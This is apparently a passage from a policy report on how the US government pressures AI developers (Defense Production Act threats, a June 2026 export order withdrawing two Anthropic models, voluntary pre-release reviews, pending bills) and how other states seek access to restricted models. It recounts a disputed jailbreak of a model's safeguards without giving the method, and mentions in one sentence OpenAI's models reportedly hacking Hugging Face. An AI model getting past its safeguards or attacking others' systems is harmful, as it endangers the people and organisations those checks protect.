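A government can benefit from the DPA without issuing an order. As Baker put it, the mere availability of a power may be "sufficient leverage to achieve a result". Fighting an order takes money and management time, and executives risk prosecution if they misjudge the law, so a company may prefer to settle even if it would probably win.

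The US government had succeeded with a legally doubtful threat in 2001, when Bayer cut the price of Cipro within a day. But Bayer could accept a lower price without changing how it did business. Anthropic had made the two restrictions part of its public identity, and if it had dropped them under pressure, its staff and customers might have doubted its other commitments. Anthropic also had a reasonable chance of stopping an order in court.

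By the time of the ultimatum, Anthropic's leading competitors had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work. This left Anthropic isolated and made Claude easier to replace, but it also made it harder for the Pentagon to claim that national defence depended on compelling Anthropic in particular. Hegseth could credibly threaten to stop buying from Anthropic, which is close to what he did.

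If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a future defense secretary may find a supply chain risk designation more useful than the DPA. The secretary would not have to prove that an unrestricted model was an existing product, and the company would bear the losses while it fought the case. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business because of its designation. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves government contractors uncertain about what else might count as a supply chain risk.

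However, a designation puts pressure only on a company that wants government business or depends on others that do. It also cannot secure access by itself, because if the developer accepts the losses, the government ends up without the model, even when a health department needs it in an epidemic.

The government's June 2026 order to Anthropic restricted access to two models under export controls, so it did not test the DPA either.

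### Obtaining the same rights by contract

The government can avoid most of these legal questions by writing broad rights into its contracts before an emergency. A developer that has agreed to "any lawful use" cannot later object that the Pentagon is forcing it to sell a new product. Hegseth tried to do this across the department with his January memorandum.

The protection such a contract provides depends partly on its wording. The day after Anthropic's designation, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified work, which it said ruled out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Endrias and Rozenshtein note that the published wording may provide less protection than OpenAI's description suggests, because it ties the limits to existing laws and Pentagon policies. If the government changes a policy, the limit may change with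 it. Anthropic's restrictions, by contrast, did not depend on what the government later decided to permit.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, proposed a similar clause for AI contracts. The draft would require suppliers to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use their AI systems for any lawful purpose, and would bar those systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies. It addressed both contract terms and refusals that come from a model's safeguards, which are quite different problems under the DPA.

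A developer can decline to sign, but it loses the agency's business, and if every agency uses the same clause, it cannot sell to a more flexible agency instead. A large developer with many private customers may be able to bear that loss, but a smaller company that depends on federal contracts would have little choice.

Even an irrevocable licence, like a compulsory one, only gives permission to use a model, so the contract must also require the developer to keep the service running, provide enough computing power and supply newer models. The contract would not normally cover a model the developer had never offered for sale. A health department planning for an epidemic would therefore need to negotiate in advance for early access to unreleased models, and the developer could ask a high price.

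### Renewal and reform of the DPA

Most of the DPA's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended them to 11 December in a stopgap spending law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) sets out the amendment. The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and the president signed it on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

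Congress had not agreed on the next step by early December. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* on 3 December that Senate leaders hoped to combine another stopgap with the annual defence bill and other measures. Unless Congress renews the DPA in that package or separately, most of its powers, including those in Title I, will lapse on 11 December.

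The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to none in April 2026, would renew the expiring powers for longer, to 30 September 2031. It would also restrict the use of Title I, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The president can now issue a priority order whenever he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defence. Under the bill, he could do so only to address a national emergency or natural disaster that he had declared, or a public health emergency that the health secretary had declared. As of August, the Senate had no companion bill.

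In June, House members also offered an amendment to the 2027 defence bill that would reform the DPA. The text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would prevent the president from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for more than a year. He could extend that period by up to 180 days if he reported to Congress that national defence required it.

The emergency requirement would have made Hegseth's threat somewhat harder to carry out, since a disagreement over contract terms is not obviously an emergency. But presidents can declare national emergencies fairly easily, and courts have rarely questioned whether one exists. The requirement would barely restrict a health department during a declared epidemic, and the bill would make public health more prominent in the act's definition of national defence. The changes to Title I that the Congressional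 Research Service describes concern when the president may act and who administers the system. They would not settle whether a developer must supply its model without usage restrictions or train a new version of it.

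## The June 2026 order that withdrew two Anthropic models

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, the Commerce Department used a different law to take two of the company's models off the market in one evening. Anthropic obeyed this denial order at once, though it had not complied when Hegseth threatened to use the DPA. Officials have since cited the same power when asking developers to cooperate.

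### From a voluntary review to a worldwide shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company held it back from wide release. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary review for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

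A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and officials could help choose those partners. An earlier version of the plan allowed up to 90 days, according to The Information. The order also stated that its section on frontier models did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to government bodies and selected partners, and Fable 5, a weaker version with safeguards against hacking, to the public. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic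 models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides then negotiated almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Anthropic could then restore both models to all its customers from 1 July.

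### Two accounts of the flaw

The dispute was about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side. He said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had got past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In his view, the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon.

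The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. A senior White House official said the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that other companies had also raised warnings.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. It had received only verbal evidence from the government. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had worked with Anthropic and spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards. Anthropic admitted that no developer can make a model perfectly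 resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that nearly all new releases would stop if the government recalled every company's models over narrow jailbreaks.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A demonstration that finds only minor flaws can still prove that a safeguard fails, and the government had to worry about what a more determined attacker might get by the same method. But withdrawing Fable did not protect anyone from the work shown in the demonstration if other models on sale could also do it.

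Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models, but he gave no basis for thinking the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Asked in July whether Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the government had made its own assessment. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026).

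### How export law reached a model on American servers

US export controls cover some technical information as well as goods. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Foreign persons include engineers on temporary work visas but not US citizens or permanent residents, so the letter covered some of Anthropic's own staff.

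An article in Lawfare estimates that up to 70% of technical staff at leading AI companies are foreign-born, and concludes that such a rule locks out most of their engineers. That conclusion is probably an overestimate, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. Still, as Rozenshtein pointed out, the rule could exclude some of the people needed to fix the flaw.

BIS normally publishes draft rules for comment before adopting them. It can avoid this delay by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company needs a licence for particular exports. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the method familiar but the breadth of this letter unprecedented. Kessler said BIS did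 not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, a power it had never used. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

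A Harvard Law Review essay points out that the second ground is hard to reconcile with a ban on Canadians and Germans. The government's best answer is probably that a Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a Canadian customer, so a ban limited to a few countries would be easy to evade.

The legal case also depends on what the government was controlling: the model's weights, certain outputs or any use of the model.

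Export law fits model weights best, because they are the technology itself. A Biden administration rule put weights on the control list in January 2025, but in May the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule. A control on weights alone would not have affected customers' remote access, and would have applied mainly to foreign employees who could reach the files.

The government could instead control dangerous outputs, such as code for attacking a computer network. The regulations define "technology" partly as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, which arguably includes some of a model's answers. But most answers are harmless, so to justify a total ban on this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous ones, which made the argument over the jailbreak legally important.

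The 12 June letter went further and treated any remote use by a foreign person as an export of the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had held that using software over a network is not an export if the supplier transfers no technology or source code. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it had none.

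The order was therefore plausible as a control on weights and arguable as a control on outputs. It was weakest as a control on all use, the part that cut off Anthropic's customers. One of those customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

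### Why stopping a model is easier than obtaining one

BIS only had to tell Anthropic that it needed a licence and then not grant one. To compel supply under the DPA, an official would have to place a contract and overcome the company's grounds for refusing it.

A denial order is also easier to enforce than an order to supply a model. Anthropic obeyed within hours, and anyone could check by trying to use the models. A developer forced to supply a model has to keep providing computing power, repairs and technical help, and officials may struggle to tell deliberate delays from real faults.

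Court delays also put more pressure on a company under a denial order, which loses customers every day it waits for a judge and so has a strong reason to settle. If the government instead orders it to supply a model, the company can usually keep serving everyone else while it sues.

The power would do little against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, and it reached Americans in June only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government knew this and used export law to remove the models for everyone. If so, a developer could limit the next order's effect by verifying its customers' nationality in advance and continuing to serve Americans.

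A government can use a denial order to bargain for access by offering to lift it on certain terms. In the 26 June letter, Lutnick wrote, without elaborating, that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The State of AI reported that he also kept the right to change the list of approved users or bring back the licence requirement. The government thus gained influence over who could use a model and when. Nothing made public about the settlement shows that Anthropic gave up any of its usage restrictions.

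The US government also wants more dependable access. A presidential memorandum from early June directed national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company could disable or change an AI system they relied on without the government's knowledge and approval. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that the government then cut off its own allies in this way. If a developer refused to sign the contract, the government could threaten export controls as one of those "other means".

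This kind of pressure would be less useful to a US health department that wanted an unreleased model during an epidemic. The model would have no customers to cut off, so the government would have to threaten the developer's other products. Hospitals and drug researchers might be using those products, and a judge might well question whether the threat was related to exports.

### The review system that followed

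On the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The company said the government had requested this and knew who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called it "bad news". The administration approved a wide release about two weeks later.

This was voluntary in that no law required OpenAI to wait. But the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) described the voluntary framework as backed by the threat of immediate export controls, and Kessler more or less confirmed this in July. When a congressman asked him how the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The Next Web (2026) reported that industry representatives had told Politico they were afraid even to press the White House for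 clearer rules, in case it retaliated.

The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The executive order defines covered models by their hacking abilities, so a model that was exceptional only at designing drugs might not qualify. The health department also has no role in the review the order set up.

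Also in October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, Fortune, 2026). The group told developers to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). One of its members, the senior Pentagon official Emil Michael, vowed in an interview to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government (*Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, The Information).

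If "cooperate" means letting officials test a model before release, Michael was threatening to enforce a review that the president had called voluntary. The term could also come to include dropping usage restrictions, in which case the Pentagon could repeat its February demand to Anthropic with a more effective threat.

The government has probably used its influence in more cases than have been made public. On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than outsiders knew. He did not name the models or explain the legal basis for stopping them.

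### The request to pause cryptography research

The NSA has also reportedly tried to limit how developers use models internally. On 3 December The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, and that any further work would go to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed the request by the next day (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

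The companies had told the government they had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind internet encryption. VandeHei reports that Google had also described unexpectedly fast progress, though to a lesser extent, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. He could not establish whether all the companies had paused.

Officials described the danger inconsistently in public. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, three federal bodies, including the NSA, reported no immediate and widespread threat in a joint statement, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

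Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) replied jointly on 5 December without mentioning a request or announcing a pause. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They defended the research, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

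The NSA would have had trouble turning this request into an order under export law. BIS could perhaps have barred foreign employees from the project, but American researchers who kept their results inside the company would not seem to be exporting anything. A request avoided that problem, and both companies had reason to stay on good terms with the government.

The reported terms would also have given the NSA a form of access without the weights or a formal right to use the models. By coordinating with the remaining researchers, the agency could learn what the models had discovered and perhaps influence what they worked on next.

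### The case for a blocking power, and the objections

Many critics of the June order accept that the government needs some power to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called that same month for the government to be able to block a model if independent testing found unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Transformer likewise argues that private companies should not decide what risks society has to bear. Another argument for giving the power to the executive is that it can act quickly, whereas people could misuse a model for months while Congress debated or a court held hearings.

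The objections are mostly about how the government used its power. It had published no threshold that Fable 5 failed to meet, and Anthropic could not know in advance what would satisfy officials. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

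Kessler answered a call for more rulemaking by saying he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He is right that fixed rules may not keep up with new models, but BIS could publish a threshold and revise it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS list the technical features that worry it under a holding category in the existing regulations, so that every developer would know when to expect controls.

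The government may have good reasons to keep a method of bypassing safeguards secret from the public, but it could show the method to the developer and a judge. Anthropic said that when it had to comply, it had received neither a written explanation nor a detailed account of the concern.

The accusation of favouritism is harder to judge. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, and it reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But the government also delayed OpenAI's release two weeks later, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic after 18 days. Improvised safety policy explains these events at least as well as a desire to punish Anthropic does.

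Even so, the system makes favouritism easy to practise and hard to detect. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of Trump, describes how officials could secretly name the Republican Party's national committee a "trusted partner" before an election but exclude its Democratic counterpart. A president could also hold back one company's model while letting a rival he had invested in release its own. The think tank accepts that presidents may need to restrict models temporarily. It wants Congress to require disclosure, guarantee access to the courts and perhaps let lawmakers overturn a decision.

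### Bills before Congress

Several bills would give the government clearer powers over frontier models. The table draws on Mayer Brown, Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None of the bills had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Stage or sponsor | Main power for the government |
|---|---|---|
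| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House in January 2026 | Regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bipartisan bill from July 2026 | Order the shutdown of systems capable of "catastrophic harm" |
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Evaluate models and block dangerous ones |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Evaluate models and approve advanced ones before release |
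| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Put evaluators inside companies, block models and limit how fast capabilities grow |

The Remote Access Security Act would fill the largest legal gap in the June order, but as an export law it would give the government no direct power over American users. The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down a dangerous system. Its sponsors introduced it after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, an incident that export law was not designed to address.

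The MONITOR Act would replace the current informal approvals with a legal requirement. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it might leave developers unsure how to avoid being blocked. The SAFE AI Act would let officials examine unreleased models most closely, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

These powers allow a government to test, block or shut down a model, but not to make a developer supply one. Under the SAFE AI Act, for instance, a government evaluator might find a model that a health department needed in an epidemic. The department would still have to persuade the developer to share it, or turn to the DPA.

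## States without a frontier developer: who received Claude Mythos Preview, and what leverage they have

A health ministry outside the United States cannot use the DPA or American export law, and a developer in California can ignore most of its orders. The ministry has to ask for access and find ways to put pressure on a developer that refuses. The distribution of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model for finding software flaws, is the best evidence of how this works in practice, because many governments wanted the model in 2026 and few got it quickly.

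### How Anthropic chose the users

On 7 April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received remote access.

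The first group to receive Claude Mythos Preview was mainly American and included nobody from the EU, according to Semafor's *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos model to bolster bloc's cybersecurity*. In mid-April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to give British banks access next. Within the US government, the NSA had the model, but CISA, which helps banks and power plants defend themselves against cyberattacks, did not, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

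Anthropic made these choices itself, but in late April the White House opposed its plan to expand the programme from roughly 50 organisations to 120, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. An official objected that the extra users might misuse the model and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve them without slowing the service for federal agencies. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing new participants with the government.

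On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, a bigger expansion than the one officials had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company worked with the US government for several weeks beforehand, so officials had probably changed their minds or won concessions. On the same day, President Trump signed the executive order that lets officials help choose the early users of new models. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* argues that this makes taking part in the government's voluntary review a commercial advantage that developers will find hard to give up.

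Anthropic looked for organisations whose software many others depend on, and required each one to meet its security standards. The expansion brought in more companies from power, water, health care, communications and hardware. Anthropic estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

This approach makes sense if the aim is to repair as many important flaws as possible with a limited number of users. When a software company fixes a widely used program, it protects customers everywhere, including in countries where nobody has the model. But the approach favours global suppliers and very populous countries. Costa Rica, which declared a national emergency over a ransomware campaign in 2022, has only about five million people. Anthropic did not describe the 100 million figure as a minimum, so a small state could still qualify, but its government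 would not be an obvious candidate.

Anthropic did not publish a list of countries, so outsiders cannot be certain which regions did not receive Mythos Preview. NDTV named seven countries in the June expansion: India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. India is the only one that is not rich, and none is in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. Organisations in those regions may have been among the recipients NDTV did not name.

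### How long India and the EU waited

Indian payment companies, including Razorpay and Pine Labs, asked Anthropic for Mythos Preview within days of the launch, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* reported that the Indian government negotiated with both the company and Washington. In June, fewer than ten Indian organisations received access, including both government agencies and private companies, according to Metro Vaartha.

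After the US export order later that month, S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, asked at a summit in Washington for an assurance against "abrupt cutoffs". US officials told him that access would not be an issue for "trusted partners", according to *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). That left open who counts as a trusted partner and who decides.

In July Krishnan was still negotiating, and he described US export restrictions as a hurdle. Meanwhile, CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, had set up a "war room" that used other models to search for flaws. Officials estimated that these models had 60% to 70% of Mythos's capabilities, according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). CERT-In gained access to Mythos in early November, seven months after the launch. Free Press Journal's *India's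 Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* reported that the agency planned to start slowly so that "the cure should not be worse than the problem".

The EU applied more public pressure. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament demanded access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a hearing, citing short notice. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the European Commission access to one of its own models, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

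Anthropic invited ENISA to join Glasswing after meeting Commission officials in San Francisco on 29 May. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, the EU first had to set up security safeguards. ENISA had no working access when the US order arrived on 12 June. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, which were already using Mythos Preview, kept their access. The US letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so when Anthropic kept ENISA out, it may have been acting out of caution rather than because the letter clearly required it.

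Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations even after the Commerce Department withdrew its controls at the end of June, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing it in September, five months after the launch, for defensive purposes only and without access to the newer Mythos 5.1.

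OpenAI provided access much faster. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI had an obvious interest in looking more helpful than its competitor. ENISA may also have been better prepared after spending the summer on the arrangements for Mythos.

### What a state could do within days

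India and the EU have more bargaining power than almost any other government without a leading developer. If their cybersecurity agencies had to wait months for access, a weaker state needs to know whether any pressure would work in the few days an emergency may allow.

A government can quickly send an order to a developer's local office and threaten its staff with fines or arrest, but a sales office is unlikely to have the model's weights. A local data centre that runs the model is a better target. India has been pressing for Anthropic's models to run on servers in the country, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*. Indian authorities could then seize those servers, but a developer that feared seizure would keep its most restricted models in its home country.

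India could also use its patent law within days. Under section 92 of the Patents Act, the central government can open a patent to compulsory licensing in a national emergency by publishing a notification. Section 100 lets the government use an invention itself and agree on payment later. As with the EU's crisis licence, neither step would give India the weights. The act also excludes computer programs "per se" from patents, so a developer may have few Indian patents to license. In 2024 India's Law Commission recommended a trade secrets law with exceptions for compulsory licensing and government use. Such a law could cover weights, but it would not reach files held in the United States.

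The threat to close a market is more serious when it comes from India, which has a very large number of AI users. India can act fast, as it did in 2020 when it banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in a single day. But a ban on an AI developer would reduce the company's revenue gradually, while Indian hospitals and software firms would lose a tool immediately, in the middle of an emergency. A threat might still speed up negotiations already under way. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that American developers increasingly depend on foreign customers, which makes them reluctant to withdraw services. However, the June order overrode that commercial interest.

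Some states control things that AI companies or their suppliers need. Woodward and Rogoyski's examples are China's raw materials, Taiwan's chip factories and the Dutch company ASML, which makes advanced chipmaking machines. Few developing countries have anything comparable. The Democratic Republic of Congo is the largest producer of cobalt, but when it suspended exports in February 2025, buyers had months of stock. Cobalt is also used mainly in batteries, so an embargo would mostly hurt companies with no influence over an AI developer. Kenya can offer geothermal power to data centres, but cutting off the electricity would stop a model from running without giving Kenya access to it.

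Data may be more useful, particularly at the start of an epidemic, when the first country affected holds virus samples and patient records that researchers elsewhere want. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending avian influenza samples to the World Health Organization's laboratories because foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The WHO's members did not agree until 2011 that manufacturers receiving such samples should provide vaccines or other help in return. A state that withheld samples today would also delay research into a cure for its own patients.

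States can buy access jointly within days only if they have already organised themselves. African Union members agreed a joint contract for Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine in March 2021, and regular deliveries began in August. Remote access to a model requires no manufacturing or shipping, so a regional health agency with a contract and vetted users could start using one much sooner. Without those preparations, the governments would first have to agree on who pays and who gets to use the model.

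Trade retaliation has usually been slow. Brazil began a WTO case against American cotton subsidies in 2002 and did not get permission to retaliate until 2009. That permission included suspending American intellectual property rights and helped Brazil win a financial settlement. A 2025 Brazilian law lets the government suspend such rights without waiting for the WTO. Brazil can therefore threaten retaliation sooner, but the law gives it no way to obtain a model. A smaller state would also have to expect a response from the United States that could hurt it more than being refused access to the model.

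International commitments do not help states get access in an emergency. UN General Assembly resolutions, the BRICS countries' 2025 statement on AI and the declaration from India's AI summit in February 2026 all support wider access, but none obliges a developer to provide it. Even close allies had trouble raising the matter in June. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's chief executive at the G7 summit a few days after the export order but did not discuss it.

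A government's quickest option is usually to ask a competing developer. If the US government has restricted a model, the government seeking access also has to ask Washington, because the developer may not be allowed to help even if it wants to.

### Why Brazil and Thailand had more leverage

Brazil and Thailand got cheaper HIV drugs because they could make or buy copies if the patent owner refused to lower its price. The table compares their position with that of two states seeking a closed AI model in an emergency: India and a small low-income state, such as Malawi.

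| Condition | Brazil and Thailand, HIV drugs | India, closed model | Small low-income state, closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published instructions | Yes, in the patent | No | No |
| Another source | The same drug from Indian factories | Competing or open-weight models, perhaps less capable | The same alternatives, but few chips to run open-weight models |
| Sales the company could lose | Significant | Large | Very small |
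| Ability to withstand US pressure | Enough | Considerable, but India needs American chips and models | Little |
| Time to negotiate | Months or years | Days | Days |

India has alternatives to a closed model, so CERT-In could start searching for flaws before it had Mythos. This gives a developer some reason to offer good terms before a large customer gets used to a competitor. But Brazil's alternative was the same drug at a lower price, whereas India's substitutes were less capable than the model it wanted. Threatening to use a substitute gives a state little leverage if only one unreleased model can do the job.

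The developer's home government also has more control over access to frontier models than it had over access to medicines. The United States could punish Thailand for importing generic drugs, but it could not stop an Indian factory from shipping them. The June order, however, stopped Anthropic from serving foreign customers. Remote access may also end once a trade dispute begins, whereas drugs already delivered still work.

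Brazil and Thailand had time for long negotiations because HIV patients needed treatment for years. If a government takes three months to reach an agreement during a cyberattack, even a good agreement may come too late to prevent the damage.

India's main advantages over a small state are its population, its engineers and the number of organisations whose failure would have international effects. Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?* points out that India was included in Glasswing although it belongs to neither NATO nor the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. A country like Malawi gives an AI developer no comparable reason to consider it, and it depends too heavily on foreign aid to risk a dispute with Washington. Its best chance of getting a closed model is probably through a larger body, such as the African Union's health agency.

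In some emergencies, a small state can benefit without using the model. If virologists in Europe use a closed model to discover a drug, Malawi needs only the drug, and a compulsory licence could help it get that. Malawi's banks also benefit when an American company uses Mythos to repair software they run, as long as they install the update. But these benefits depend on the companies and researchers with access working on problems that matter to Malawi.

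### Open-weight models as a fallback

A state that cannot get a closed model can download an open-weight one, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka compared benchmark scores and put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

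These are averages, and a state may care about one particular ability. Raschka compared publicly available models, so the gap to an unreleased model, like the one the health ministry wants, could be considerably longer.

British and American government evaluators tested an earlier version, Kimi K3, in July, and Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results. In one test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in a web browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, whereas the most capable closed models did so about 20 times on average. Another test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer might not have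 got the same results.

Those tests measured attacks, and defenders can often manage with less capable models. According to The Next Web, Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw that Anthropic had presented as a discovery by Mythos. Recognising a flaw is easier once somebody has found it, but good engineers can do a lot by directing a weaker model to the right code.

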